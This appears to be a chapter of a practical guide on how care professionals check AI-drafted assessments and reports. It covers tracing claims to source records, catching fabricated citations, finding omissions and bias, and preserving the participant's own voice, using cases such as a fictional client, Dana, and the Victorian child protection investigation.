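A supervisor can't take over the author's check, because she wasn't at the visit. She also doesn't have time to read everything. If eight staff each sign 20 documents a week, five minutes on each would take her more than 13 hours. She can read a sample and ask how the author reached a conclusion, but the author still has to be able to explain it.

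Employers have to put the supplier's duties in the contract. NHS England expects the care organisation to control how the supplier uses personal data and to give the supplier clear instructions, including on data retention. McLaughlin and colleagues tell organisations to consider contractual liability fully. A contract might require the supplier to warn customers before it changes the underlying language model, because a check that worked for the old model's drafts may miss new kinds of error.

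The author can be blamed for errors in an AI-drafted record. BASW has described disciplinary cases against social workers over errors in AI output that they had not properly checked. The supplier responds to concerns about errors by saying that its outputs are first drafts.

That reply is partly fair. Morgan said that Magic Notes, his council's scribe, can't put anything into the social work records system, so a person has to copy the text across. But calling the output a "first draft" doesn't show how often the software omits something important. A social worker can ask a colleague why their first draft leaves out a fall, but can't usefully ask a scribe. A council also can't claim large time savings from a tool while treating its output as rough work that needs a thorough rewrite.

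In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. Social workers are in a similar position in some ways, since few of them choose the software, their caseload or when the recording is deleted.

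The usual reply is that professionals can't delegate their duties. A social worker who signs a trainee's report is accountable for it, and the same applies to an AI draft. This rule protects the participant, who needs one identifiable person to explain the statements made about her. If the author could blame the employer, and the employer could blame the supplier, Dana might never find out why her report includes the statement that she can't cook.

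Both arguments are partly right. Elish's fits badly where the author has real control. A reviewer usually has more time than a pilot with seconds to act, and can delete a sentence, reopen her notes or write the document herself. The reply about delegation shows that the author has a duty, but not that she is the only person who has failed in one. Having a duty also doesn't restore time or evidence that her employer has taken away.

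A useful test is whether a competent colleague with the same time, training and records would probably have caught the error. Suppose one social worker has the transcript and half an hour free, but only glances at a draft before pasting it in with the wrong child's name. A colleague would have caught that, so discipline may be reasonable. Another social worker has had no training and has 25 drafts to sign by Friday. She misses an omission in one whose recording the system has already deleted. Most colleagues would have missed it too. She should have raised these problems before signing, but disciplining only her would leave the next person in the same position.

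Nobody can detect certain errors from a single summary, however carefully they check it. One example is the gender bias that Sam Rickman found in one model's summaries, which a social worker can't see by reading one man's summary. Finding it requires comparing many summaries, so that job belongs to the employer and the supplier.

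## Checking the facts against the source record

Dana's therapist can find the factual errors in her draft using only her own notes and a literature search. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who reads the draft before the source record will probably find it harder to notice what is missing.

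### List what the document must contain

Before opening the draft, the therapist reads the source record and lists what an adequate report on Dana must include. Her notes contain five items: Dana made tea unaided, left the stove on once, has fallen twice since March, said she can cook if someone's in the room, and doesn't want anyone there at night. The therapist then looks for each item in the draft. Because she is looking for the falls, she soon sees that they are missing.

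A list should work better than the prompts and lessons that failed to reduce omissions in the flight simulator experiments, because it shows the reviewer what to look for. Those experiments didn't test a list, however.

The list for a long assessment might have 20 or 30 items. It helps to go through the headings on the form and to ask what has gone wrong since the last assessment. The list should include anything that could change the reader's decision, even if it weakens the case for funding. If Dana had safely cooked a whole dinner one evening, the list should include that.

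A transcript alone isn't enough to compile the list. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe on 100 simulated interviews about people's medicines, which pharmacists had filmed with camera glasses. With audio alone, the scribe left out 358 of 2,160 details and got the strength and form of the medicine right 28% of the time. With video, it left out ten details and got strength and form right 97% of the time. The researchers had tuned the scribe's instructions for video, so tuning them for audio might improve the audio result. But tuning can't recover a detail that nobody said aloud, so a list made only from the transcript would have the same gaps as the draft.

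Handwritten notes also have gaps. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing finding that staff never recorded 50.5% of the patient problems they discussed aloud. It therefore helps to make the list on the day of the visit, while the professional can still add things from memory, and to skim the transcript if there is one.

### Trace each claim to its source

The next step is to split the draft into claims that could each be true or false on their own. "Since her fall in June, Mrs Lee has needed her son's help to shower" contains four: she fell in June, she needs help to shower, her son provides it, and the need began after the fall. If Mrs Lee has needed help for years, the fourth claim is false, even though the first three might be right. Someone reading quickly would recognise the fall, the shower and the son, and move on without checking when the need began.

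The reviewer then looks for each claim in the source record. She marks it "supported" if a passage backs all of it, "contradicted" if the record shows something different, and "unsupported" if she finds nothing either way. A few words in the margin, such as "notes, 4 May" or a time in the recording, are enough to show where a supported claim came from and would help her answer a tribunal's questions a year later.

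The person checking the draft corrects any claim that the source record contradicts, unless the sources disagree with one another. If a man says he hasn't fallen but a hospital letter records that he broke his wrist in a fall, the report should include both accounts and give the source of each.

An unsupported claim may still be true. The therapist might clearly remember Dana steadying herself against the hallway wall, even though she didn't write it down. She can then add a late entry to her notes, with the date she wrote it, and keep the claim. If the claim only sounds like something Dana would do, the therapist should delete it.

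An AI draft may cite the file, but its citations don't show that a claim is right. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six AI models write entries in simulated radiology records. In some cases the researchers put a misleading statement into one of the outside documents, and 58% of the models' wrong statements in those cases cited that document. The models opened it in 83% of attempts, whether or not they made an error, so the researchers concluded that the models had misjudged the information rather than missed it.

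A reviewer has to read the source passage and ask whether its author was in a position to know. A neighbour's comment that Dana "never eats" is evidence of what the neighbour thinks.

### What to check first

If a ten-page report contains 200 claims and each takes 30 seconds to trace, checking them all takes an hour and 40 minutes. Reviewers won't always have that long, so they should start with the claims that can do the most harm if wrong and are easy to get wrong by a single word or number. These are names, dates, doses, risks, negations, who said what, and anything copied from an earlier file.

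Even with video, the scribe that Menz and colleagues tested recorded 36 details incorrectly, including nine dates of birth. A wrong name or date of birth can attach an otherwise accurate note to the wrong person. The scribe also recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg, and changed "when required" to "one or two tablets at night". A support worker who followed the altered instruction could give someone tablets every night that they only needed occasionally.

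The reviewer should check risks such as falls, choking, fire and self-harm early, because staff and funders act on them. The reviewer should check whether the draft mentions each risk, how serious it is and when the last incident happened, since a fall last week calls for a different response from a fall in 2019.

Negations can also be wrong. The scribe in the medicines test recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. A quick precaution is to search the document for "no", "not", "never" and "denies", and trace each sentence containing one back to the source record. A line such as "no concerns about medication" needs particular care because it may only mean that nobody asked.

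For who said what, the reviewer needs to check the speaker as well as the words.

Material from earlier files can mislead even when it is accurate. The altered documents in the radiology study included old findings that could be mistaken for current ones, unsupported claims by third parties, and information about a different examination. Among other errors, the researchers looked for examinations recorded as done when the file held only an appointment confirmation. A care report could similarly say that someone "attends physiotherapy weekly" when the file holds only a referral letter. The reviewer should check the date of the original document and whether the fact is still true.

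### Correcting Dana's draft

| In the draft | In the source record | Mark | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana "is unable to prepare meals" | She made tea unaided, left the stove on once, and said she can cook if someone's in the room | Contradicted | Replace the claim with these three facts |
| Nothing about falls | Two falls since March | Missing | Add both falls |
| A study that backs the recommendation | No such study exists | Unsupported | Delete the study and any claim that depends on it |

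Correcting the first line to "Dana can prepare meals" would replace one unsupported claim with another, because tea isn't a meal and the therapist has not watched Dana cook one. The report should give Dana's remark as her own account. The note about the stove should also include whether the therapist saw it happen or heard about it, a detail only she can supply.

The notes say how many times Dana fell and over what period, but not where she fell, what caused the falls or whether she was hurt. A funder would want these details, so the therapist should phone Dana and ask.

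### Checking a citation

An NDIS report with the same fault as Dana's reached the Administrative Review Tribunal in 2025. In the report, a behaviour support worker requested more funding for a participant, in a claim worth $1.6 million (Karp, 2025, *NDIS Report*). The worker had used AI to "generate ideas" for the report. The tribunal found that it cited a nonexistent journal article and miscited another.

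A chatbot can attach a made-up reference to an idea it suggests, and that reference may end up in the report even if the worker uses the chatbot only for ideas and writes every sentence herself.

Courts often encounter AI hallucinations, typically fake citations. Damien Charlotin's database of legal decisions about them lists 1,502 cases. Most of its entries for August 2025 involve lawyers or people representing themselves, but Butler is included because of the expert reports.

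A reviewer can first check that a cited work exists by searching for its exact title in a research database or on the journal's website, then compare the authors, year and journal with those in the report. A working link isn't enough. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes a copyright case in which an expert for the AI company Anthropic used an AI tool to format her citations. The tool formatted some correctly but falsified one. The false citation still linked to a real article, so someone who only clicked the link could have missed the error. Anthropic said that a manual citation check had also missed it, and the court questioned how that could have happened.

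The expert had asked for help with formatting, not research, so it makes sense to check citations last, after any AI tool has finished with the document.

Proving that a cited work doesn't exist can take a long time. In Murray v Victoria, the Federal Court of Australia described how staff at a legal service searched their own database and then public ones for the reports cited in a document's footnotes. They concluded that most of the reports didn't exist and that others were cited incorrectly. An author can spare other people this search by saving a copy of everything she cites. If she can't get a copy, she should remove the citation.

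Next, the reviewer opens the cited work and checks that its findings match the claim. She should also check any quotation word for word, because AI tools invent quotations as well. The Divisional Court's judgment in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, about lawyers in England suspected of filing unchecked AI material, treats fake quotations and fake citations as typical problems.

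A cited work can be real and still be the wrong source. Paoli (2025) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a US$290,000 report with alleged AI errors, including papers that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, but Karp reports in a later article that two academics questioned why it cited their work, raising concerns that the firm had merely replaced false references with real ones of little relevance.

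Dana's therapist could make the same mistake if she deleted the invented study and asked the chatbot for a real one to replace it. She should instead check what evidence there is for the claim. If she finds none, she has to delete the claim too.

The last check is whether the research applies to this person. Suppose the therapist finds a real study in which overnight checks reduced injuries among care home residents over 75. Dana is 34, has a brain injury and lives alone in a flat, so the study provides very little evidence about her. A closer match might be worth citing if the report explains the differences. People with rare conditions may never have a study that fits them exactly, so requiring one would leave them with no research to rely on.

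The NDIS Commission requires behaviour support plans to be evidence-informed, so a practitioner who removes a false reference may need to find real evidence to replace it. The Commission funded a University of Queensland summary of the literature on good plans, which would be a much better starting point than a chatbot's list of references.

### Links to the transcript

Some scribes link each sentence of a draft to the part of the transcript it came from, which makes claims quicker to trace. The scribe in the medicines test supplied a full transcript and still images of the packaging. Menz and colleagues found these were enough to resolve all ten of its omissions. They measured the scribe's accuracy but did not test how many errors a pharmacist would catch with these aids in routine work.

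A link to the transcript doesn't help if the transcript is wrong. In the orthodontic test where "16 hours" became "ten minutes", a reviewer who followed a link from the finished note would find "ten minutes" in the transcript and mark the claim as supported, with more confidence than if she had never looked. She could only catch the error by listening to the recording, checking her notes, or knowing that ten minutes a day is too short for an orthodontic facemask. Links to the audio are therefore more useful than links to the text. Playing the relevant few seconds is worthwhile for a dose, a risk or a negation.

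Links also don't help reviewers find omissions, because a reviewer can only click on sentences in the draft. Software could in principle highlight important parts of the transcript that the draft doesn't use. O'Kane and colleagues list automatic flagging of likely omissions as a possible future development.

### Automatic checkers

Other software compares a draft with its sources and flags whatever doesn't match. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a checker for damage reports on medical devices. It uses fixed rules for structured items (dates, identifiers and numbers). If the date in the source is 3 November, the checker accepts that date in any format but flags 4 November. For ordinary sentences, it measures how close the meaning is to something in the source. It detected over 83% of hallucinations in the structured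 items and 72% of invented statements.

At those rates, the checker would miss 28 of every 100 invented statements. The result may not apply to care reports, which contain fewer serial numbers and more judgements about people. Similarity measures can also miss negations, because "can cook alone" and "can't cook alone" are about the same subject and share most of their words. Someone should still check the negations by hand.

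The radiology study by Eminovic and colleagues tested checks that ran before a model could save anything to the record. Eleven rules covered such things as whether a cited source existed and was current. A second language model then looked for contradictions with the sources, important omissions, and errors in certainty, negation and timing. Each of the six models attempted 91 versions of the tasks under each of three arrangements, making 1,638 attempts in all.

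| Checks in place | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a second AI model | 13.2% |

The full set of checks cut serious errors by about a third, but roughly one attempt in eight still contained one, such as a finding on the wrong side of the body. The improvement from rules alone was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers planted misleading information in nearly half the cases, so everyday error rates could well be lower. The tests took place in October 2026 with recent models, so old technology doesn't explain the remaining errors.

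Between 64% and 68% of the actions that the checks blocked would have been fine. These percentages don't measure how often the checks block correct entries. An earlier test of the second model gives a better idea of that, since it wrongly stopped three or four of 20 correct sequences of actions.

Needless alarms did little harm in the simulation, because blocked entries went back to the AI model for revision and the models completed about as many tasks successfully as before. In a care service, the alarms might go to a social worker, who could easily get into the habit of dismissing them if two out of three were needless. Menz and colleagues warn of this kind of alert fatigue.

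Reference checkers are narrower. Charlotin has built one called PelAIkan, using his database. A tool like this could save a therapist time by flagging a suspicious reference, but she would still have to judge whether a real study applies to Dana.

### When the checker finds nothing

A checker that flags nothing can make a reviewer less careful. A green tick on a draft may have the same effect as the lack of an alert from the computer aid in the flight simulator, though that experiment didn't involve documents.

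Checking software could reduce the number of errors caught. Suppose a careful social worker catches 80 out of 100 invented statements on her own, and her employer buys a checker that catches 72. If she keeps checking just as carefully, and her misses are unrelated to the software's, together they will catch about 94. If she stops checking because she trusts the software's tick, the total falls to 72, fewer than she caught alone. If the software doesn't look for omissions, the ones she used to catch may also go unnoticed.

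A tick, like a link, can be wrong because the source record is wrong. The checker compares the draft with the record it has been given, so if "ten minutes" is an error in the transcript, a note that repeats it will pass. This is one reason the tribunal's rule against relying only on an AI tool to verify its own output is sensible.

The safest time to look at the checker's results is after the reviewer has finished her own list and traced the most important claims. She can then use the results to find what she missed. An employer could have the supplier hide them until she records that she has finished both steps.

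## Checking professional language and the participant's voice

A report can mislead even when every fact matches the source record. If Dana's therapist restores the two falls but the draft calls them "some unsteadiness", a funder will picture something much milder, although the phrase isn't exactly false. The therapist therefore has to check what the wording suggests as well as what it states, and make sure the report still includes Dana's own words and wishes.

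### How wording changes the meaning

In each of these invented examples, the draft starts from something that really happened.

| What happened | Wording in the draft | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dana left the stove on once | "Dana leaves the stove on" | One event became a habit |
| A man hit a support worker, who needed stitches | "He can display behaviours of concern" | The reader can't tell how serious it was |
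| A woman turned down a shower twice | "She is non-compliant with personal care" | Two decisions became a character trait |
| A daughter said her father gets muddled about bills | "He lacks capacity to manage his finances" | A relative's remark became a legal finding |

Changing a verb's tense can change how certain a statement sounds, as in the stove example, and so can dropping "may" or "probably". The Irvine clinicians corrected this kind of error when they replaced "due to" with "likely due to".

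"Behaviours of concern" is a standard phrase in disability services and kinder than many of the alternatives. But it covers everything from shouting to breaking someone's arm, so a new support worker can't plan a safe shift from the phrase alone. The report also needs to state what the participant did, how often, and whether anyone was hurt.

A euphemism can also shift blame. *Enabling Child-Centred Case Recording in Children's Social Work* (O'Keefe, Geddes and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 26 practitioners from two English councils. One practitioner discussed the phrase "you are in a relationship with an older man", written about a teenager. The phrase makes the teenager sound like a willing partner, when the adult may be abusing her.

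Labels are a problem partly because colleagues copy them from one document to the next. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, a simulation study of AI-generated nursing care, warns that calling a female patient "demanding" may skew how staff manage her symptoms. In one of the English councils, a case note described a child as "smelly", and a manager asked how the child would feel reading that at 18. Deleting the word would be a mistake if the smell was a sign of neglect, but "His clothes smelled of urine on three visits" is less insulting and much better evidence.

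Legal phrases need the most care because the reader may act on them. In England and Wales, mental capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that someone lacks it. The phrase "lacks capacity" probably appears in thousands of the documents used to train a language model, and the model can produce it even if nobody has done an assessment. "Minimum necessary" caused similar trouble in the Butler case. When a reviewer finds such a phrase, she should check who made the finding and when. If nobody made one, she should replace the phrase with a description of what happened.

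### The Victorian child protection report

*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), describes a case in which wording played down a serious risk. OVIC regulates privacy in the public sector of Victoria, Australia. In December 2023, the department responsible for child protection told OVIC that a worker had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court, which uses such reports to help decide whether a child needs protection.

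The child's parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later presented the same doll as a strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys".

OVIC found that this content was inaccurate. A reviewer who checked each claim separately might still have approved it, because the child did have a doll and dolls do suit young children. The passage was misleading because it presented evidence of danger as evidence of good parenting. To notice this, a reviewer would have to read all the report's references to the doll together.

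The report also used the words "alleged misconduct". "Alleged" was fair, since the parents had only been charged, but "misconduct" was too vague. The department told OVIC that the wording minimised sexually deviant and violent behaviour and described the adults too positively.

The form itself may have contributed, because these court reports include family strengths and protective factors, and a language model that has to write about strengths will tend to produce some. This is only a guess about what happened in Victoria, but it is a good reason to check any section meant for positive information.

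The team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the unusual language and the inadequate risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The flawed version did not change any decision about the child.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT and said it saved time and made the work look more professional. The worker also claimed to have checked and modified its output. OVIC doubted that the worker had checked it carefully, given what remained in the report.

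The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. These uses are unconfirmed, because the reviewers often couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or poor practice had caused a problem, and sometimes disagreed. One document praised a parent's "genuine care and unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing". None of these other cases had the same potential effect on the assessment of risk.

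The court report's odd style helped to expose it. It also contained American spelling and nonsensical sentences. Reviewers shouldn't rely on such clues, because a current model can write plain Australian English on request. A smoother draft could have contained the same judgement about the doll.

OVIC ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools, and to block access to them until 5 November 2026. A ban prevents staff from producing misleading reports with these tools, but the manager's failure to notice the passage about the doll was a separate problem.

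### Differences that a single reader can't see

A lawyer could notice the doll passage because both descriptions were in the same document. Some misleading wording, such as the gender bias in Gemma's summaries, is visible only across many documents. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) found this bias in summaries of a London council's real records about 617 older people. Social workers had written short descriptions of each person's needs between 2010 and 2020.

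Rickman used a language model to make a second version of each description with the person's gender swapped. Software then checked that the two versions matched apart from the gendered words. Rickman left out cases where sex could legitimately matter, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. Four models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

The two versions of each description contained the same facts, so a fair model should have mentioned health problems about equally often for men and women. Llama 3 did, but Gemma did not.

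| Number of words about | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma's gaps in the table are between 5% and 10%, but some individual words differed much more. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. "Despite" appeared 753 times for women and 478 for men, often in sentences about how well a woman was managing. In Llama 3's summaries, no word differed significantly between men and women.

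In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that a man of 84 had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, it wrote that she was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary named delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

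Gemma mostly left out the women's problems or described them vaguely, rather than inventing problems for the men. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses, so a reviewer who looked only for hallucinations would have found almost nothing wrong.

Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone than the women's. But councils allocate care by need, so a blunt account of someone's difficulties may get them help sooner than a flattering one. Rickman did not test whether staff who read the summaries would give men more care, though it seems likely that some would.

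The 2019 models from Google and Meta could also add a loaded judgement for only one sex. Meta's BART added a sentence to a woman's summary, but not to the man's, about her continuing to make "unwise decisions about her care needs". The word "unwise" appeared 12 times for women and five times for men. That difference could be chance, but even one unfair use could affect how a social worker treats someone.

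Rickman tested small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, both 2024 models. According to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on care records with current models, so it is unclear whether the problem remains. Llama 3's good result also may not hold for other tasks. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

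Suppose a social worker reads ten of Gemma's summaries about women and ten about men. At the rates Rickman found, "unable" would appear about 0.7 times across the women's summaries and once across the men's. She couldn't notice that difference, especially since her real clients would have different needs. Each summary might also look fair against the notes, because "manages her daily activities" and "unable to access the community" can both be defensible descriptions of the same person.

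An employer can look for such patterns with a swapped-pair test like Rickman's. It could take 100 past notes, change only the person's sex in a copy of each, and run both versions through its tool several times. Repeats are necessary because a model may summarise the same note differently each time. Staff can then count words such as "unable" and "despite", and read the pairs side by side for differences that word counts don't show.

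A small test will catch only large differences. With 100 notes and six summaries of each version, "unable" would appear about 45 times for women and 60 for men if the tool behaved like Gemma, and that gap could be due to chance. The test would easily detect Gemma's tendency to begin women's summaries with "The text describes" instead of describing the woman.

Rickman recommends similar tests for ethnicity and other legally protected characteristics and has published the code. Testing an AI scribe would take more work because a recording also contains a voice. An employer could have actors read the same script, or ask the supplier to run swapped transcripts through the part of the software that writes the summary.

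### What the participant's voice includes

Participant voice includes what the person wants, what they refuse, where they disagree with the professional or their family, and what they changed their mind about, so a quotation at the top of a report is not enough to convey it. Joung and colleagues point out that social work records help determine who is eligible for support and whose needs the welfare system recognises. Leaving a person's wishes out of the record can therefore affect the support they receive.

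Practitioners in O'Keefe and colleagues' focus groups disagreed about how to quote children. One would change a child's words if they included slang or swearing, another wanted to record exactly what the child had said, and a third summarised but quoted the important parts. The third approach seems best for most documents. A full transcript would make the important remarks hard to find, and a reworded remark is no longer a quotation. If a teenager says "this place does my head in", the record can quote her or report that she is unhappy there, but it shouldn't put "I find the placement challenging" in quotation marks.

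Speech recognition can also change people's words when no one has requested edits. The University of Western Australia's *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias* describes a system that didn't recognise "Boorloo", the Noongar name for Perth, and replaced it with something more familiar. A reviewer who knows the participant's dialect or community is more likely to notice such a change, but may still need the audio.

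Summaries then move the language further from ordinary speech. In BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, several social workers called AI-generated documents "very academic and very formal" and "not as person-centred". Person-centred writing focuses on the individual and what matters to them, rather than on the service.

Asking the tool for a more person-centred tone can create a worse problem, as when one redraft added words that nobody had said. This could happen because person-centred documents usually contain people's hopes and preferences, and a model can make up plausible ones. The danger is greatest in care plans written in the first person, where "I like to feel safe in my kitchen" looks like Dana's own statement even without quotation marks.

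The professional can fix the tone herself, for example by replacing "mobilises independently" with "walks on her own". If she uses a tool for this, she should compare the new version with the previous one and check every added statement about the person. This check has to come after the last AI redraft.

### Human-written records also lose people's voices

Comparing AI drafts with an ideal record would be unfair. O'Keefe and colleagues note that reviews of child abuse cases have repeatedly found the child's voice missing, and many of those cases predate AI scribes. One practitioner described having ten minutes to write a record before the next task, and sometimes not thinking about whether it focused on the child. Another, when writing for the court, imagined the parents' barrister looking over their shoulder.

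In one of the two councils, some teams now write records as letters to the child, such as "Jack, today we had a meeting about your schooling." Staff found this quicker and more natural. But one survey respondent had seen writers "fluff over" difficulties in such records to avoid being too direct, so that the real issue was lost. A person's kind wording can therefore hide a risk, much as ChatGPT's did in Victoria.

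The study involved only two councils, and 41 of the 564 social workers invited to take its survey replied. The study can't show whether AI drafts preserve more or less of a child's voice than human-written ones. An AI scribe could plausibly record more of a child's exact words, because it captures sentences that a tired social worker would forget, but less of the child's silence and body language.

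Observations matter most when someone has little speech. Practitioners told O'Keefe and colleagues that they relied on observation for babies and for some children with additional needs. One practitioner would record that a baby smiled or sat up, then add an "assumed" view on the baby's behalf. This can be useful if the reader can tell the observation from the assumption. An AI redraft that merges them might turn "he smiled when his grandmother came in" into "he wants to live with his grandmother".

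### Interpreters and communication aids

When someone speaks through an interpreter, the English words in the record are the interpreter's. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested how two AI scribes handle interpreter errors. Three Spanish-speaking medical students played the patient, clinician and interpreter in five scripted appointments containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors, and the researchers ran the recordings through both scribes.

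One scribe carried 11 of the 20 errors into its notes (55%) and the other carried 12 (60%). Both were much more likely to repeat errors in interpreting the patient's words than the clinician's. The first scribe repeated eight of the ten patient errors and three of the ten clinician errors, and the second repeated all ten and two.

In one scene, a patient said in Spanish that she didn't hear well and sometimes had ringing in her ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", which contradicted her. In another scene, the interpreter left black stools out of the clinician's question, and both notes recorded that the patient had denied having them, though nobody had asked her about them in a language she understood.

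These results don't show that a scribe is worse than a clinician's own notes. A clinician who spoke no Spanish would probably have repeated every error in the interpretation of the patient's words. The first scribe avoided two of them, apparently by using the original Spanish, and so recorded a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out. The test was small and scripted, and it used August 2025 versions of the scribes. Counting a few borderline cases differently would lower the rates to 45% and 55%.

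A note can also record the clinician's words accurately but miss that the patient was told something different. In one scene, the clinician told the patient to take painkillers every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six. The researchers reasonably counted this as an error that the scribes had not repeated, but the patient would still have gone home with the wrong instruction, and nothing in either note would have shown it.

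When an interpreter is present, the record should say so, name the language used, and state that any quotation is an interpretation. If a relative interpreted, the record should say that too, because the relative may have a stake in the answer. For an important wish or refusal, someone who speaks the language can listen to that part of the recording. The professional can also ask the participant, through the interpreter, to explain in their own words what they have agreed to.

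If a man points to a picture of a house on a communication board, an audio recording contains only the support worker's voice saying "so you want to go home". The professional needs to write down the question, what the man did and which pictures were available, because the board may have had no picture for "stay with my friends". If he uses a device that speaks for him, the reviewer should also check that the transcript attributes its voice to him.

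### Checking the voice and reading the draft back

The reviewer can start with the quotations. She should compare each one with the recording or notes, and check who said it, what question came before it and whether the person later took it back. Quotation marks should contain only the person's exact words. If her notes contain only a paraphrase, she should report it as a paraphrase.

Then she can go through the draft and mark each statement as something the participant said, something the professional saw, or something the professional concluded. Sentences that mix these need splitting. "Mr Lee is anxious about bathing because of his fall" might become "Mr Lee said he hates the bath. He gripped the rail throughout. I think his fall in May may have made him afraid." A reader can then disagree with the conclusion without doubting what Mr Lee said.

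She should also check the source record for wishes and refusals that the draft omits, as she would for missing facts. She can search a transcript for phrases such as "I want", "I don't want" and "I'd rather", but people often refuse less directly. For example, someone who changes the subject whenever a day centre comes up may not want to go.

Finally, the professional can read the draft back to the participant, who is the only other person who was there for the whole conversation and knows what they meant. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports written comments from carers in England, several of whom wanted the person being assessed to see the summary and be able to correct it. One commenter asked whether the AI would notice if someone changed their mind, or "just take the first answer".

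The main part of that study was the survey experiment in which carers read about a social worker's assessment of a man or woman called Alex. The carers rated each version of the story from 1 to 5 on nine measures of fairness. The analysis covered 1,102 carers, after 25 failed an attention check. These are four of the average ratings:

| The process... | Social worker's typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
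|---|---|---|---|
| Let Alex express themselves | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Aimed to fully understand Alex's situation | 3.87 | 3.69 | 2.95 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |

Typed notes and a checked AI summary did not differ significantly on six of the nine measures, including transparency. Typed notes did better on the other three: privacy, collecting only necessary information and treating Alex as a person. An unchecked AI summary did significantly worse than both on every measure except collecting only necessary information.

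Control received the lowest rating in all three versions of the story, even when the social worker typed the notes without AI. Alex did not see the social worker's notes in any version. Reading the notes back might have raised those ratings, although Meers and colleagues did not test this. Their survey measured how fair the process seemed rather than whether the notes were accurate. Only 10% of the carers had been through a needs assessment themselves.

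Reading a report back to the person works only if they can follow it. They may need short sentences read aloud, large print, pictures or an interpreter, as well as breaks and a supporter they have chosen. Few people could listen to a whole ten-page functional assessment, so the professional might read the quotations, wishes, main findings and recommendations, and offer the full report as well. She should do this in private if the person may be afraid of someone at home, and leave out confidential information about other people.

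The way she asks also matters. "What have I got wrong?" makes it easier to object than "Is that all right?", which invites a yes, especially from someone who depends on the service. She could also ask the participant to describe the plan in their own words, to find out what they had understood.

If the participant corrects a fact, the professional should check it and change the draft if the participant is right. If the participant disagrees with a professional opinion, the professional doesn't have to change it, but should record the disagreement and the reasons for it. For example, a mother might say that the social worker mistook her silence for indifference when she was trying not to cry. Even if the social worker's view stays the same, the court should know about the mother's explanation.

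Children may be particularly likely to miss this opportunity. In the councils O'Keefe and colleagues studied, parents and carers received copies of assessments and reports, but it was less clear that children consistently saw them.

### Dana's quotation and her refusal of night support

Dana's therapist wrote down one sentence in Dana's exact words: "I can cook if someone's in the room." She also noted that Dana doesn't want anyone there at night, but didn't record how Dana said it. A redraft could distort both statements in professional-sounding language.

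| Possible wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Dana acknowledges that she cannot cook alone" | Dana didn't say this, and "acknowledges" makes it sound like a confession |
| "Dana can cook with support" | "Support" could mean hands-on help, but Dana mentioned only someone being in the room |
| "Dana is reluctant to accept overnight support" | "Reluctant" suggests that she would agree with a little persuasion |
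| "Dana lacks insight into her needs at night" | Her disagreement becomes a symptom of her brain injury |

The last one is the most damaging, because any further objection from Dana would seem to confirm it. Some people with brain injuries do have limited awareness of their difficulties. But that is a professional finding that needs its own evidence, and Dana's wish to be alone at night isn't enough.

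For cooking, the therapist can use the quotation alongside what she knows about the tea and the stove. She should ask Dana why she wants someone in the room. Dana might need reminders about the stove, or she might be able to cook safely but feel nervous since her falls, and those would call for different help.

The draft omits Dana's refusal of night support. It recommends overnight checks, so a funder would assume that Dana had agreed to them or at least hadn't objected. The therapist can write "Dana told me that she does not want anyone in her flat at night", without quotation marks. When she phones about the falls, she can ask why Dana objects and whether the objection also covers a phone call or an alarm, because the notes mention only a person being there.

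She can then read the passage back to Dana over the phone. If she still thinks someone should check on Dana at night, Dana's objection belongs beside that recommendation, where the funder will see it.

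## Checking the recommendations and the reasons for them

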